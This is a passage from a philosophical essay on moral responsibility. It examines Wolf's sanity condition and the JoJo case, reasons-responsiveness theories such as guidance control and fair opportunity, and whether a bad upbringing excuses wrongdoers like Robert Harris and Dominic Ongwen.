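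Wolf points to the wide agreement among us and to how well our outlook helps us find our way around the world and satisfy our needs. Neither point helps much, since everyone at JoJo's court presumably agrees with him and his needs are very well satisfied. Wolf admits that her grounds don't justify smugness and that time will reveal blind spots in our outlook. Her better point is that people can only judge using the best understanding they have. The same is true of the factual half of sanity, since a psychiatrist who calls a belief delusional also relies on her own view of the facts. Still, people disagree far more about values than about factual questions such as whether the neighbours are robots, so they should be slower to declare anyone insane because of his values.

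Fields's *Commentary on "Sanity and Irresponsibility"* discusses Wilson's attempt to avoid the problem with a morally neutral test of sanity. Wilson agrees with Wolf that responsibility requires sanity, but objects that her second criterion, knowing right from wrong, assumes a particular moral theory. He replaces it with seven marks of practical rationality that he takes from Edwards. JoJo counts as sane by this test, and Wilson welcomes this result because it means JoJo can still be blamed.

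Fields doubts that the list is neutral. Wilson gives its seventh item as having values that one holds or would hold without coercion, but Edwards had written "freedom, enlightenment and impartiality", and impartiality is already a moral idea. It is part of both utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and it rules out ethical egoism, the theory that an act is right if it best serves the agent's own interests. Wilson also appeals to value pluralism, the view that there are several incompatible ways of living well, each with its own virtues. Fields replies that pluralism applies only to morally acceptable ways of living, so applying it already requires a standard of right and wrong.

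Fields seems to be right, as JoJo's case shows. If impartiality is on the list, JoJo probably fails, since it is hard to believe that he would favour torture on a whim if he gave his prisoners' interests the same weight as his own. Without it he passes, but the test no longer measures what Wolf was interested in. Anyone who wants a sanity condition that exempts JoJo has to accept that it contains some moral content and argue openly for that content.

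Wolf also considered whether her view makes every wrongdoer insane, since it ties sanity so closely to being right about the world. She replied that a person can have an ability without using it. A man who steals from a charity tin and hides the money, for example, knows that he shouldn't. But she accepted that any wrong act is some evidence that the agent could not see what was wrong with it, and that perhaps only an insane person could commit the most horrendous crimes. This has the uncomfortable implication that the worse a crime is, the stronger the evidence that the criminal was not responsible for it.

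### Does the condition need moral facts?

Faraci and Shoemaker object that Wolf's view is "too strongly realist". It treats blindness to the wrongness of torture like blindness to a physical object, and so seems to require moral facts that are part of the fabric of the world. Many philosophers deny that such facts exist. Others are constructivists, who hold that moral truths are in some way the product of reasonable people's agreement. Faraci and Shoemaker think that on these views JoJo's failure to "recognise" that torture is wrong would not in itself indicate any incapacity. It might only mean that he grew up in extreme isolation, without real human relationships.

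Wolf's wording suggests moral realism, but her sanity condition can hold without it. People invented the rules of chess, and someone may still be unable to learn them. If morality consists of the rules that reasonable people would agree on, moral sanity is the ability to work out roughly what those rules are and why others would insist on them. JoJo may lack that ability as completely as, on a realist view, he would lack the ability to detect moral facts.

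If nothing is really right or wrong, then nobody can know right from wrong and so nobody is sane in Wolf's sense, but there is also no wrongdoing to blame anyone for. The objection has most force from a relativist who holds that right and wrong depend on each society's standards. By the standards of his father's court, JoJo knows right from wrong very well and does nothing wrong, so the relativist has trouble even stating the problem that JoJo was meant to raise. Wolf needs to assume that JoJo is mistaken, and most people troubled by the case already assume it.

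### Not knowing and being unable to know

Faraci and Shoemaker's other objection is harder to answer. Someone who doesn't know that torture is wrong may still be able to find out. The M'Naghten rule, as Wolf quotes it, is about what a person knows, but she explains it as a matter of what he is *able* to know, and nothing in the story establishes that JoJo is unable to know that torture is wrong. He even seems to know the difference between right and wrong, in the sense that he thinks some things should be done and others should not, though he is mistaken about which group torture belongs in.

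They agree that his ignorance is unusual. A tourist who makes a friendly gesture may not know that it is obscene in the country she is visiting, but she knows that it is wrong to insult people and will apologise as soon as somebody explains. JoJo knows that he is showing ill will towards his prisoners but doesn't know that this is wrong, and telling him so might have no effect on him.

Faraci and Shoemaker argue that if ignorance this deep excuses JoJo, the deep self view can explain why without a sanity condition. They reason that someone who does not know what her behaviour amounts to does not will the action people blame her for. This is plausible for the nurse with the mislabelled vial, who chose to inject medicine, not poison. It is much less plausible for JoJo, because people blame him for torturing prisoners, and that is what he chose to do.

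They themselves suggest that JoJo is to blame after all, because he should have known. He had many chances to notice what was wrong with his way of life, and his upbringing made them difficult but not impossible to take. The more difficult it was, the less blame he deserves. An advantage of this view is that it allows for degrees. Wolf too speaks of "less than full responsibility" when she extends her verdict to people whose societies encouraged them to do wrong, such as slaveowners.

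Wolf could insist that the JoJo of her story can't learn, since her case against the deep self view needs only one possible agent of this kind. But it isn't clear what "can't" means here. Someone who speaks only English can't speak French, although she could learn it. If sanity is the ability to see that torture is wrong without any further teaching, then JoJo lacks it, but so does anyone else with a sincere and deep-rooted moral mistake, and Wolf's condition exempts far too many people. If sanity is the ability to learn that torture is wrong, JoJo may well have it. He presumably loves his father and would be outraged if someone tortured Jo for fun, and a patient teacher could build on that reaction.

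Wolf's remarks about self-correction suggest a reading between these two. She says that sane people have the resources to correct their own values, so perhaps JoJo is sane if he could come to see his mistake using the values and reasoning he already has, together with the experiences that come his way. This standard is sensible, but whether JoJo meets it depends partly on his surroundings. A JoJo who never hears anyone object to torture might fail to meet it, even though he would see the point at once if someone did object. Calling him insane would be misleading, since he lacks only an opportunity. Another JoJo might hear objections every day and be unable to see their point. Wolf's story is compatible with either, but her diagnosis of insanity fits only the second.

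### JoJo's victims

Suppose JoJo has a man tortured to death for bowing too slowly. The man's sister will resent JoJo, and it would be presumptuous to tell her that she is making a mistake. P. F. Strawson held that resentment is a response to ill will, and JoJo did bear her brother ill will. If a man steps on your hand, learning that he didn't see it changes how you feel about what he did, but JoJo's ignorance that the killing was wrong does not make it any less contemptuous.

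Watson described the same difficulty in a note to the introduction of his anthology, before Wolf published the JoJo story. He had watched a television documentary about an American Nazi, whom he loathed and would gladly have seen dead. He did not see moral discussion with the man as possible, and found him "all the more detestable for that." Watson thought this exposed a tension in his ideas about responsibility, because he believed both that a responsible agent must be potentially responsive to moral criticism and that nothing deserves blame more than an evil character.

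His later distinction between attributability and accountability removes some of the tension. JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him, so the sister is right to think him vicious and to hate him for it. But Russell (2024) explains in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"* that Wolf's subject is accountability, or whether a person deserves praise or blame. The sister's resentment may also involve a demand that JoJo acknowledge what he did to her brother and answer for it, and Wolf's argument counts only against this demand.

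Even here, Wolf has to show that the demand is unfair to JoJo. Showing that it is futile isn't enough, because people often demand apologies they know they will never get from wrongdoers who understand perfectly well why they owe them. The best reason for thinking the demand unfair is that JoJo had no chance of meeting it. The sister, however, may think he could have understood if he had once listened to a prisoner. She and Wolf would then disagree about what JoJo was able to do, but agree that it matters.

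## The ability to recognise and act on good reasons

Wolf and the dead man's sister disagree about what JoJo was able to do, but the deep self view doesn't take such abilities into account. Several philosophers, including Wolf, instead base responsibility mainly on these abilities. On their theories, an agent is responsible for an action if she was able to recognise the reasons for and against it and to act on them, whether or not the action expressed her values. This makes weakness of will much easier to explain. The man who accepts a third glass of wine acts against his values, as the kleptomaniac does, but he could have refused it. The theories differ over which reasons an agent must be able to recognise, and over whether she must have been able to act otherwise on that occasion. Both differences affect what the theories imply about JoJo.

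### The Reason View

Wolf proposed her version in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) and developed it in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), where she called it the *Reason View*. On this view, an agent is responsible if she is able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, explain that Wolf divides this into the ability to work out what one ought to do, which is close to what she elsewhere called sanity, and the ability to turn that knowledge into action. An agent has an ability when she has the skills and knowledge the act requires and nothing prevents her from using them, so a skilled pianist in handcuffs is unable to play.

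Wolf presents the view as a middle position. The deep self view is too weak, since JoJo satisfies it, and what she calls the Autonomy View is too strong. It requires the agent to be the ultimate source of her own choices, with nothing outside her determining them. Wolf thinks that not even reason could bind such an agent, so the agent would have to be able to choose on no basis even when she had a perfectly good one. Suppose two people see that they should pull their hands out of a fire, and both do, but one of them could also have left her hand there against every reason she had. This extra power would in extreme cases look more like a kind of madness, and it is hard to see why anyone would want it or why it would make her more responsible.

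On this view, a responsible agent doesn't need to be able to act badly, but it can still have plenty of choices. Wolf holds that reason often leaves several good options open, so someone deciding between nursing and teaching may be able to do either for the right reasons.

### Why blame differs from praise

Wolf applies the same condition to praise and blame, but it makes the ability to do otherwise necessary only for blame. Someone who has done the right thing for the right reasons must have been able to do so, whether or not she could have done anything else. Someone who has done wrong had that ability only if she could have done right instead, which means that she could have done otherwise.

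Wolf's example of praise is a woman who sees a child drowning and jumps in without deliberating. Wolf stipulates that the woman understands the situation so well, and is so committed to doing right, that letting the child drown is unthinkable to her, so she could not have done anything else. It would be odd to withhold praise because she couldn't have done otherwise. But people withhold blame from a kleptomaniac when they learn that she couldn't have stopped herself, and Wolf thinks the same goes for someone whose terrible childhood left him unable to see what he should do.

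Few philosophers have followed Wolf. Russell quotes Watson's remark that, as far as he knew, she and Dana Nelkin were the asymmetry's only adherents. Russell also quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid on an ancient author's remark that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid thought that this, taken literally, praises Cato's constitution and not Cato. Most people would still think better of the woman who couldn't leave the child than of one who seriously considered leaving. Reid could accept that she has the finer character and still deny that she deserves credit for the rescue. The example therefore supports Wolf less clearly if praise means giving credit than if it means admiration.

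Nelkin defends the asymmetry by appealing to fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often take blameworthiness, but not praiseworthiness, to involve liability to a sanction. It seems unfair to impose a sanction, even a reproach, on someone who could not have avoided the wrong, but thanking someone who could not have acted otherwise does not raise this problem. Nelkin has also used the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a thief ought to have left the wallet alone, he was able to do so. If the woman on the beach ought to have saved the child, as she did, it follows only that she was able to save him, not that she could have done otherwise.

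Fischer and Ravizza agree with Wolf about the rescuer but think blame works the same way. They adapt Frankfurt's example of Black and Jones. A man has decided to push a child off a pier into violent surf. Max wants him to succeed and has secretly put a device in the man's brain that will make him go through with it if he wavers. The man pushes the child without wavering, so the device only monitors him. He could not have done otherwise, but he is surely to blame for what he did.

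Wolf sometimes limits her claim to people whose *psychology* makes their bad acts inevitable, and a standby device may not count as part of the man's psychology. Fischer and Ravizza therefore offer a second version, in which Max implants in the man an irresistible desire to push the child that would take effect only if he began to reconsider. This desire is part of his psychology, but it still plays no role in what he does, and he still seems blameworthy.

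Fischer and Ravizza argue that Wolf generalised from too narrow a range of cases. In her examples of blameless wrongdoing, whatever makes the act unavoidable also produces it, as the kleptomaniac's compulsion produces her thefts. The device on the pier makes the act unavoidable without producing it. They allow that a weaker asymmetry might survive, in which people can deserve praise for a good act even when what made it unavoidable also produced it, but never blame for a bad act produced in this way. This is enough for Wolf's purposes in JoJo's case, since his upbringing produced his cruelty.

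The stronger asymmetry may survive as well. *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin 2013) holds that someone can do otherwise, in the sense that fairness requires, if he has the general ability to do so and nothing impairs it at the time. The man on the pier passes this test, because a device that only monitors him impairs nothing. However, this uses "can" more broadly than usual. Most people would say that a man who happily stays in a room, unaware that someone has locked the door, could not have left.

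### Rose and the exams

If blame requires the ability to do otherwise, determinism again threatens blame. According to what Peter van Inwagen named the Consequence Argument, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before we were born. Neither is up to us, so our acts aren't either. Anyone who accepts both this argument and Wolf's condition on blame has to conclude that in a deterministic world nobody is to blame for anything.

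Wolf answers with a story about Rose, a professor who watches a film on television when she ought to be marking exams. In the story, God wants people not to be psychologically bound to choose as they do, but he makes them out of matter that obeys strict physical laws. It is physically impossible for Rose to mark the exams that evening, but her psychological history and the laws of psychology don't together rule it out. Wolf thinks this psychological ability is the kind that matters for blame. Tony, another character in the book, resembles JoJo. His upbringing psychologically prevents him from doing right, so he isn't fully responsible.

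Fischer and Ravizza suspect that the story is convincing only because so little is at stake. People don't much mind if blaming Rose for watching television is slightly unfair, but they find it harder to accept blaming a murderer who was physically unable to do anything except pull the trigger. Fischer and Ravizza also reverse the story, so that God cares most about the physical facts and fits Rose's psychology to them. Her abilities are the same in both versions, so God's priorities can't be what makes her responsible.

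Russell worries instead about how to tell Rose from Tony. For all anyone knows, some combination of stress, lack of sleep and childhood experiences fully explains why Rose turned on the television. Wolf concedes that it is often uncertain how hard it would have been for someone to do better. But if every failure has an explanation of this sort, wrongdoers in general begin to look like Tony. To avoid this, a theory needs a way to distinguish explanations that show a person lacked the ability from those that show only why she failed to use it.

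### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza tried to provide this in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which means that the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that the mechanism is the agent's own. By a mechanism they mean the process that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, habit, or a scientist stimulating the agent's brain. They do not require that the agent be able to do otherwise, because they think the man on the pier is to blame.

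We test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by keeping the mechanism the same and changing the reasons. Suppose the man on the pier had noticed a police boat below. If his ordinary deliberation, without interference from Max, would then have led him to stop, that deliberation responds to at least one reason. We ignore what Max's device would have done, because the device is a different mechanism and did not produce the act.

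It is less obvious how often the mechanism has to respond. Brink and Nelkin, adapting Fischer and Ravizza's ideas, define three grades of responsiveness, though they apply them to agents instead of mechanisms. A strongly responsive agent recognises every sufficient reason to act and acts on it. A moderately responsive agent does so regularly. A weakly responsive agent would recognise and act on a sufficient reason in at least one situation. Suppose Nadia, who works in a café, takes forty pounds from the till at closing time. The table shows what three versions of her would do as the reasons change.

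| The situation | Strongly responsive Nadia | Moderately responsive Nadia | Only weakly responsive Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is different | Leaves the money | Takes it | Takes it |
| A camera is pointing at the till | Leaves the money | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Her colleague will have to replace the money | Leaves the money | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Her colleague will have to replace it, but they have just had a bitter argument | Leaves the money | Takes it | Takes it |
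| A police officer is standing next to her | Leaves the money | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The first row shows why responsibility can't require strong responsiveness. The money isn't Nadia's, which is already a sufficient reason not to take it, so nobody who took it could be strongly responsive. Brink and Nelkin think weak responsiveness is too little, because it would make someone responsible even if she would do better in only one extreme situation. They settle on some form of moderate responsiveness, which they admit they have left vague on purpose.

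The table doesn't show why Nadia takes the money. In the last column, she may not see that it matters if her colleague has to pay, or she may see this and take the money anyway. Fischer and Ravizza therefore separate *receptivity*, which is recognising reasons, from *reactivity*, which is acting on the reasons one recognises. They require moderate receptivity but only weak reactivity. Nadia must be able to recognise a reasonable range of reasons for leaving the money, including some moral ones, and these must form an intelligible pattern. If she would count one camera as a reason to stop, but not two, something is wrong with her grasp of reasons. For weak reactivity, it is enough that she would act on at least one of these reasons, moral or not.

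They defend this low standard of reactivity by saying that it is "all of a piece", meaning that anyone who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. Kant made a similar point about a man who says that his lust is irresistible. The man would find that he could resist it if he knew he would be hanged, on a gallows in front of the house, as soon as he had satisfied it.

Brink and Nelkin reply with Alfred Mele's example of an agoraphobic man who stays at home even on his daughter's wedding day, though a fire would drive him out. He would react to one reason, but it seems wrong to blame him for missing the wedding, or at least to blame him fully. They also question why Fischer and Ravizza treat receptivity differently. If acting on one reason proves that someone can act on them all, recognising one reason should prove that she can recognise them all, which Fischer and Ravizza don't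 accept.

The agoraphobe seems to refute weak reactivity as a general standard. But if we required moderate reactivity instead, and measured it only by counting the situations in which someone reacts, we would excuse a ruthless Nadia who sees every reason but would stop only for the police officer. She reacts no more often than the agoraphobe does, yet she is plainly to blame, because she just prefers the money while he is struggling against a fear. For someone like him, Brink and Nelkin suggest the better test of looking only at situations in which he faces fears of a similar kind or strength. If he regularly overcomes those, he could probably have gone to the wedding. To apply this test to Nadia, we would have to identify an obstacle she faced, and there may not have been one.

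### Which mechanism, and whose?

Fischer and Ravizza could say that the fire sets off a different mechanism, such as panic, so we can't learn about the mechanism that kept the agoraphobe at home from what he would do in a fire. This would answer the example, but they would then need a way to tell one mechanism from another. Suppose the real Nadia took the money just after her argument with her colleague. If the mechanism was deliberation, it responds to many reasons, because on most days she would have left the money for the colleague's sake. If it was deliberation while furious, it may respond to hardly any. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for choosing between these descriptions and rely on people's intuitions about when the mechanism is the same. Someone who already thinks Nadia is to blame may therefore choose the first description, and someone who wants to excuse her may choose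 the second.

Brink and Nelkin avoid the problem by asking what the agent can do, since people blame and excuse agents, not mechanisms. This seems right, but they still have to decide whether her fury impairs her ability to leave the money or whether she merely failed to use that ability while furious. The advantage of their approach is that they can look for evidence, such as how she behaves on other days when she is angry, whereas no comparable evidence would settle how many mechanisms she has.

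The other part of guidance control is that the mechanism must be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by *taking responsibility* for it, which normally happens while they are growing up. A girl learns that what she decides makes a difference in the world, as when she throws a ball and a window breaks. Her parents scold her for it, and she comes to see herself as a fair target for such reactions. If she forms this view of herself on the basis of appropriate evidence, she has taken responsibility for her ordinary deliberation, and from then on for whatever it leads her to do. A process that a scientist secretly installed in her yesterday would not be hers in this sense. (How much an agent's history matters is a question about manipulation, which comes up in a later section.)

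It is strange to make responsibility depend on what people believe about themselves. A student who reads Galen Strawson's Basic Argument and sincerely concludes that nobody is ever a fair target of blame would seem to stop being responsible for what she does. Fischer and Ravizza accept that she would not be responsible if she really saw herself this way, but that seems to make responsibility too easy to escape.

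Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, drops the ownership condition and holds that an agent is responsible for what she does if and only if she could recognise reasons and act on them at the time. A difficult case for this simpler theory is a man who drinks and takes barbiturates for days while carrying a gun, then shoots a close friend while delirious. He could hardly respond to reasons when he fired, yet most people would blame him. Agule answers that we have to be careful about which behaviour we blame him for, and an obvious candidate is his decision to get into that state while armed. This seems a reasonable defence of the theory, although the friend's family would probably say that they blame him for the killing.

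JoJo can meet the conditions for guidance control more easily than those of the Reason View. He deliberates competently and would spare a prisoner for a large enough ransom, so he reacts to some reasons. He must also be receptive to some moral reasons, but these needn't include the reasons against torture. If he understands that he owes his father loyalty, or that he ought to keep a promise to a friend, he may well meet this requirement. He would then be responsible for the torture, as long as he has also taken responsibility for his deliberation. Wolf would reject this test because she thinks responsibility depends on whether he can see what is wrong with what he is doing.

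### Wallace and general powers

R. Jay Wallace's *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) sets a higher standard for an agent's moral abilities, but a lower one for her ability to act differently on a particular occasion. As Russell sets out the theory, responsible agents need *powers of reflective self-control*, which are the powers to grasp and apply moral reasons and to regulate their behaviour by them. Wallace argues that it is fair to hold someone to moral demands when she has these general powers, whether or not she was able to exercise them differently on the occasion in question.

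He compares this with what we expect of people elsewhere. It would be unreasonable to demand that a new immigrant speak the language as fluently as a native, or that someone with no athletic talent excel at sport. But we can fairly criticise a professional who drops an easy catch, because she has the skill. We don't first ask whether she could have held on to the ball this time, given the exact state of her muscles and nerves.

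Wallace thinks that compatibilists who also require a specific opportunity to do otherwise "may already have given the game away". His criticism of Wolf illustrates this. Wolf says that physical determinism didn't prevent Rose from marking the exams, because it is nothing like paralysis or physical restraint. An incompatibilist will ask how it differs, since it made marking them just as impossible. Wallace can ignore the question because he thinks Rose's general power to do her job is enough, whether she is being praised or blamed.

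Wallace's comparison with sport may support his view less well than it appears to. A fielder who drops the ball because someone grabbed her arm still has the skill to catch it, yet nobody criticises her. Wallace can excuse her on the ground that she didn't really fail to try. But it seems unfair to criticise her partly because she had no chance of making the catch, and Wolf and Nelkin start from this idea.

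It isn't clear what Wallace should say about JoJo. Russell thinks JoJo may be entirely competent by Wallace's standard, in which case Wallace would hold him responsible and Wolf would not. This is plausible if "the power to grasp and apply moral reasons" means a general ability to do so, since JoJo can probably tell when someone has cheated him and call it unfair. However, Wolf's JoJo is supposed to be unable to grasp the moral reasons against torture. If that inability is deep enough that he lacks this power, Wallace agrees with Wolf that JoJo is exempt. Wallace also says that circumstances that make it extremely difficult for someone to grasp moral demands may reduce or remove blame, so he might just blame JoJo less.

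### A fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing

Brink and Nelkin think philosophers have concentrated too much on what goes on inside the agent. They borrow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that people deserve punishment only if they had normal capacities for obeying the law and a fair opportunity to use them. A woman who drives a getaway car because the robbers have threatened her child knows she is doing wrong and is as competent as anyone. She still has an excuse, because she could not reasonably be expected to resist the threat.

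On their account, an agent is responsible for a wrong if she had a *fair opportunity to avoid it*. This requires *normative competence*, which is the cognitive capacity to recognise wrongdoing and the volitional capacity to act on that recognition. It also requires *situational control*, which is freedom from coercion and similar pressures. They argue that fairness is the basic idea by considering strict liability crimes, for which the law convicts people who were not at fault. Punishing someone for breaking an unannounced rule is unjust, and punishing someone who did everything in her power to obey seems unjust for the same reason.

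The two conditions can affect each other. Brink and Nelkin suggest that teenagers may deserve more leniency than adults for wrongs they commit in a group, because teenagers are generally worse at resisting their friends. They also suggest that a lower level of competence may be enough for blame when a wrong is especially obvious, such as murder or assault, and nobody is pressuring the agent.

All of these things come in degrees, so Brink and Nelkin conclude that responsibility does too. Someone with severe depression may find it hard, but not impossible, to do what she thinks she should. An addict may be unable to resist a craving when it comes, but able to keep himself from giving in by pouring away the drink beforehand. American criminal law has little room for such cases. It reduces murder to manslaughter when there was provocation, but otherwise it treats excuses as complete or non-existent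 and leaves differences of degree to sentencing. Brink and Nelkin would prefer a third verdict, guilty but partially responsible. Judges may choose whether to show mercy, but if complete incompetence is a reason to acquit, they shouldn't also get to choose whether partial incompetence counts at all.

Brink and Nelkin treat exemptions as unusually broad or long-lasting excuses, rather than as a separate category. A toddler's immaturity, a typical exemption, lasts for years, affects almost everything she does, and lies within her. Failing to see someone's foot in the dark, a typical excuse, lasts a moment, affects one act, and is due to the lighting. Other cases fall between these two. A phobia can last a lifetime but affect only one kind of choice, while an attack of delirium affects everything a person does for a day.

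Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's development of the fair opportunity theory can't account for ignorance of wrongdoing. On this theory, two people who do the same thing with equal capacities and opportunities are equally to blame. But if one knew it was wrong and the other, who could have found out just as easily, had never thought about it, many people would blame the first more. Brink could insist that the second deserves no less blame, since she had the same chance to avoid the wrong, but then knowingly doing wrong would be no worse in itself than carelessly failing to notice it.

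Brink and Nelkin don't judge JoJo's case, but their theory offers more options than Wolf's. Wolf tends to ask whether he is sane enough to be responsible, whereas they would ask how badly his upbringing damaged his capacity to recognise wrongdoing, and reduce his blame accordingly. Their point about obvious wrongs counts against him. Torturing people on a whim is obviously wrong if anything is, and nobody threatens JoJo, so even a limited moral capacity might make him largely responsible. Wolf could answer that the wrong is obvious to us but not to JoJo. How obvious a wrong is must depend partly on the person judging it, and once the theory allows for this, JoJo's ignorance again reduces his blame.

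### Competent in one domain, blind in another

So far these theories have mostly treated competence as something a person has more or less of overall. A head teacher might be patient and fair with his pupils but humiliate his own son every evening. He thinks he is toughening the boy up, as his father did with him, and sees nothing wrong with it. He is moderately responsive if we count every situation in which he has a moral reason to act, since he regularly recognises and follows such reasons, but if we count only situations at home, he may be as unable to recognise them as JoJo.

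Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to some moral reasons, but a man who humiliates his son at home may meet that requirement every morning at school, so it doesn't settle whether he is responsible for the humiliation. Wallace's appeal to general powers faces a similar problem, because being able to judge fairly at school doesn't guarantee being able to do so at home. The Reason View at least addresses the wrong in question, since it makes his responsibility depend on whether he could have seen that he should stop humiliating his son. Brink and Nelkin propose dividing situations by the kinds of reasons at stake, which would allow them to hold him fully responsible at school and less so at home.

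It is hard to decide how narrowly to define the domain, because almost any wrongdoer looks incompetent if it is narrow enough. Nadia could say that she is an honest person who is unresponsive only to reasons about tills at closing time. If we accepted such excuses, every failure to use an ability would count as the lack of one, and nobody would be to blame for anything.

A domain should therefore count as separate only if the person can't apply their competence from elsewhere to it. Suppose a colleague says to the head teacher, "You would never speak to a pupil like that." If he can see the similarity, he already has the ability to recognise what he is doing to his son and has been failing to use it. If he honestly and repeatedly considers the comparison and still can't see what the two cases have in common, he lacks that ability and is at least partly exempt. It may be hard to tell which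 is true of him, but Nadia's excuse clearly fails this test, because she knows that taking money from a till is like taking it from a wallet.

JoJo may be more like the head teacher than like someone with no moral sense. He could be loyal to his father and generous to his friends, and fail to recognise only the moral claims of people outside the palace. Under a theory that requires only receptivity to some moral reasons, keeping his promises to his friends would then be enough to make him responsible for torturing strangers, even if nothing he understands about friendship could have shown him why the torture was wrong.

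## Bad upbringing, corrupt societies and moral ignorance

Wolf extended her verdict on the fictional JoJo, with some qualification, to real people who act badly in ways that their societies strongly encourage, such as slaveowners in the decade before the American Civil War, Germans who became Nazis in the 1930s, and many sexist men of her father's age. As Faraci and Shoemaker present the argument, these people acted on mistaken values that they couldn't help having, which makes them partly insane in Wolf's sense and less than fully responsible.

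The extension is less convincing than the original case. An adult who joined the Nazi party in 1932 had grown up before there was a Nazi state, and some of his teachers had probably taught him better values. A Virginia planter in 1855 knew what abolitionists thought, if only because his newspaper denounced them. Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire twenty years earlier, and *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had been a bestseller. If these men couldn't help being wrong, something about their upbringing other than never having heard opposing views would have to explain it.

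### Four effects of a bad upbringing

Suppose four young planters inherit slaves from their fathers. Each hears a visitor say that a slave whose child is sold away grieves just as the planter's own mother would have grieved for him.

| What his upbringing did | How he responds to the visitor | Is he to blame for keeping slaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld knowledge: nobody he knew had ever questioned slavery | Sees the point and is horrified | Perhaps not until now, but from now on |
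| Destroyed his ability to learn | Has heard the same thing many times, and it has never meant anything to him | No, at least as far as slaves are concerned |
| Made learning harder: people he loved taught him that slaves hardly feel such things | Is uneasy, but can't quite believe it | Yes, but less than someone who could have seen it easily |
| Implanted bad values: he learned that masters are born to rule | Agrees that she grieves, and thinks his own convenience matters more | Yes, unless these values also had one of the other effects |

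Only the planter who can't learn is insane in Wolf's sense. Real upbringings usually have several of these effects at once, and implanted values can cause the others, since a boy taught that slaves always lie will learn little from what they tell him. *Blame Mitigation* (Daigle and Demaree-Cotton, 2021) describes a man who wholeheartedly accepts the misogyny he grew up with and spreads cruel falsehoods about a female politician. He is also uneducated and a poor critical thinker. If responsibility depends on ability, he is less to blame only to the extent that all this makes him less able to judge what he hears. The depth of his misogyny is otherwise no excuse, and on the deep self view it is what makes him responsible.

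Difficulty is the most common of the four effects and the hardest to assess. In *Huck vs. Jojo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) treat it as a reason to blame someone less, as they did in JoJo's case, but it should reduce blame only to the extent that it would remain if the person had nothing to lose. A planter who would be ruined if he freed his slaves finds it hard to admit that slavery is wrong, but it would be strange if he became less blameworthy the more money he made from it.

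### Robert Harris

Watson's "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) discusses the murderer Robert Harris. In 1978 Harris and his younger brother wanted a car for a bank robbery in San Diego, so they took one from two sixteen-year-old boys who were eating hamburgers in it. Harris told the boys that he wouldn't hurt them, shot them both dead, and later ate the rest of their hamburgers. Even other men on death row loathed him. California executed him in 1992.

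Watson then turns to Harris's childhood, as his sister described it to a journalist. Harris was born months early, after his father kicked his pregnant mother. His father beat him. His mother came to blame him for her troubles, and when he tried to touch her she pushed or kicked him away. At fourteen he was sent to a youth prison for stealing a car. Other inmates raped him, and he twice tried to kill himself. His sister remembered him as an affectionate little boy, but by the time he left prison he enjoyed torturing animals.

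Most people who read about Harris's childhood begin to pity him but are still appalled by him, and Watson thought that neither response cancels the other. It is hard to say what his childhood excuses. He had grown up in a country where everyone around him condemned murder, and he told his sister that he had had his chance and had taken the road to hell, so he wasn't ignorant in the way JoJo may have been. Watson suggested that people are unsettled partly by the thought that they might have become just as vile if they had lived through the same things. That is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't show that Harris lacked any ability, because if they had become murderers too, they might also have been to blame.

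A better argument for blaming Harris less is that the cruelty he suffered as a child damaged his ability to care. He may have known that the boys wanted to live but been unable to feel that it mattered. But his eating the hamburgers is equally good evidence that he could have cared and didn't. His childhood makes this damage more likely but doesn't prove it, since many people with terrible childhoods never hurt anyone.

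### Dominic Ongwen

In 1987 fighters of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group in northern Uganda under Joseph Kony, seized Dominic Ongwen, then about nine, on his way to school. The International Criminal Court's *Summary Judgment of the Appeals Chamber in The Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* (2022) accepts that the LRA indoctrinated and trained him and forced him to take part in crimes. A boy taken with him testified that their captors beat them and killed a recaptured escapee as a lesson to the others. By eighteen Ongwen was rising through the ranks. Between 2002 and 2005, as a commander in his twenties, he took part in or ordered attacks on camps for displaced civilians that killed more than 130 people. He abducted children to use as soldiers and forced abducted girls to be his "wives". The court convicted him of 61 crimes.

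Ongwen's childhood made no difference to the verdict. The court's statute excuses a defendant whose mental disease destroyed his capacity to appreciate or control what he was doing, or who acted under a threat of death or serious injury. The judges found that neither applied to Ongwen. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), they reasoned that he had chances to leave but rose in rank instead, that he contested Kony's orders when he disagreed, and that he abused his "wives" in private, when nobody was there to force him. They concluded that he had acted as a "fully responsible adult".

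These are good reasons to think nobody made him do it, but they don't settle whether he could see that it was wrong. An article in The Conversation argues that this was the real question, and that it was unjust to assume a man who had survived to adulthood by mastering the LRA's rules would share the court's ideas of fairness and mercy. In a filing to the International Criminal Court (2022), his lawyers cited evidence that his moral development was frozen and "child-like".

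There was evidence on the other side too. The International Criminal Court's sentencing decision (2021) cites Catherine Abbo, an expert witness who assessed Ongwen's development from documents. She placed his moral reasoning at the highest, "post-conventional" level, at which people can judge their own group's rules by wider principles. She also thought his good early years at home had made him more resilient. Her assessment doesn't prove much by itself, because someone can reason well about morality in an assessment and still be blind to the people he is attacking.

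Ongwen's own complaints may be more revealing. At a peace meeting in about 2004, he threatened to kill people and repeatedly complained that his education had been interrupted. At his sentencing hearing he spoke for an hour and three quarters, and the judges noticed that he said a lot about his own suffering but showed no empathy for his victims. He seems to have understood that taking a boy from his family and making him a soldier does the boy a terrible wrong, yet he did it to other boys. He had suffered the same crime he was committing, whereas JoJo perhaps had no experience that could have shown him what was wrong with torture.

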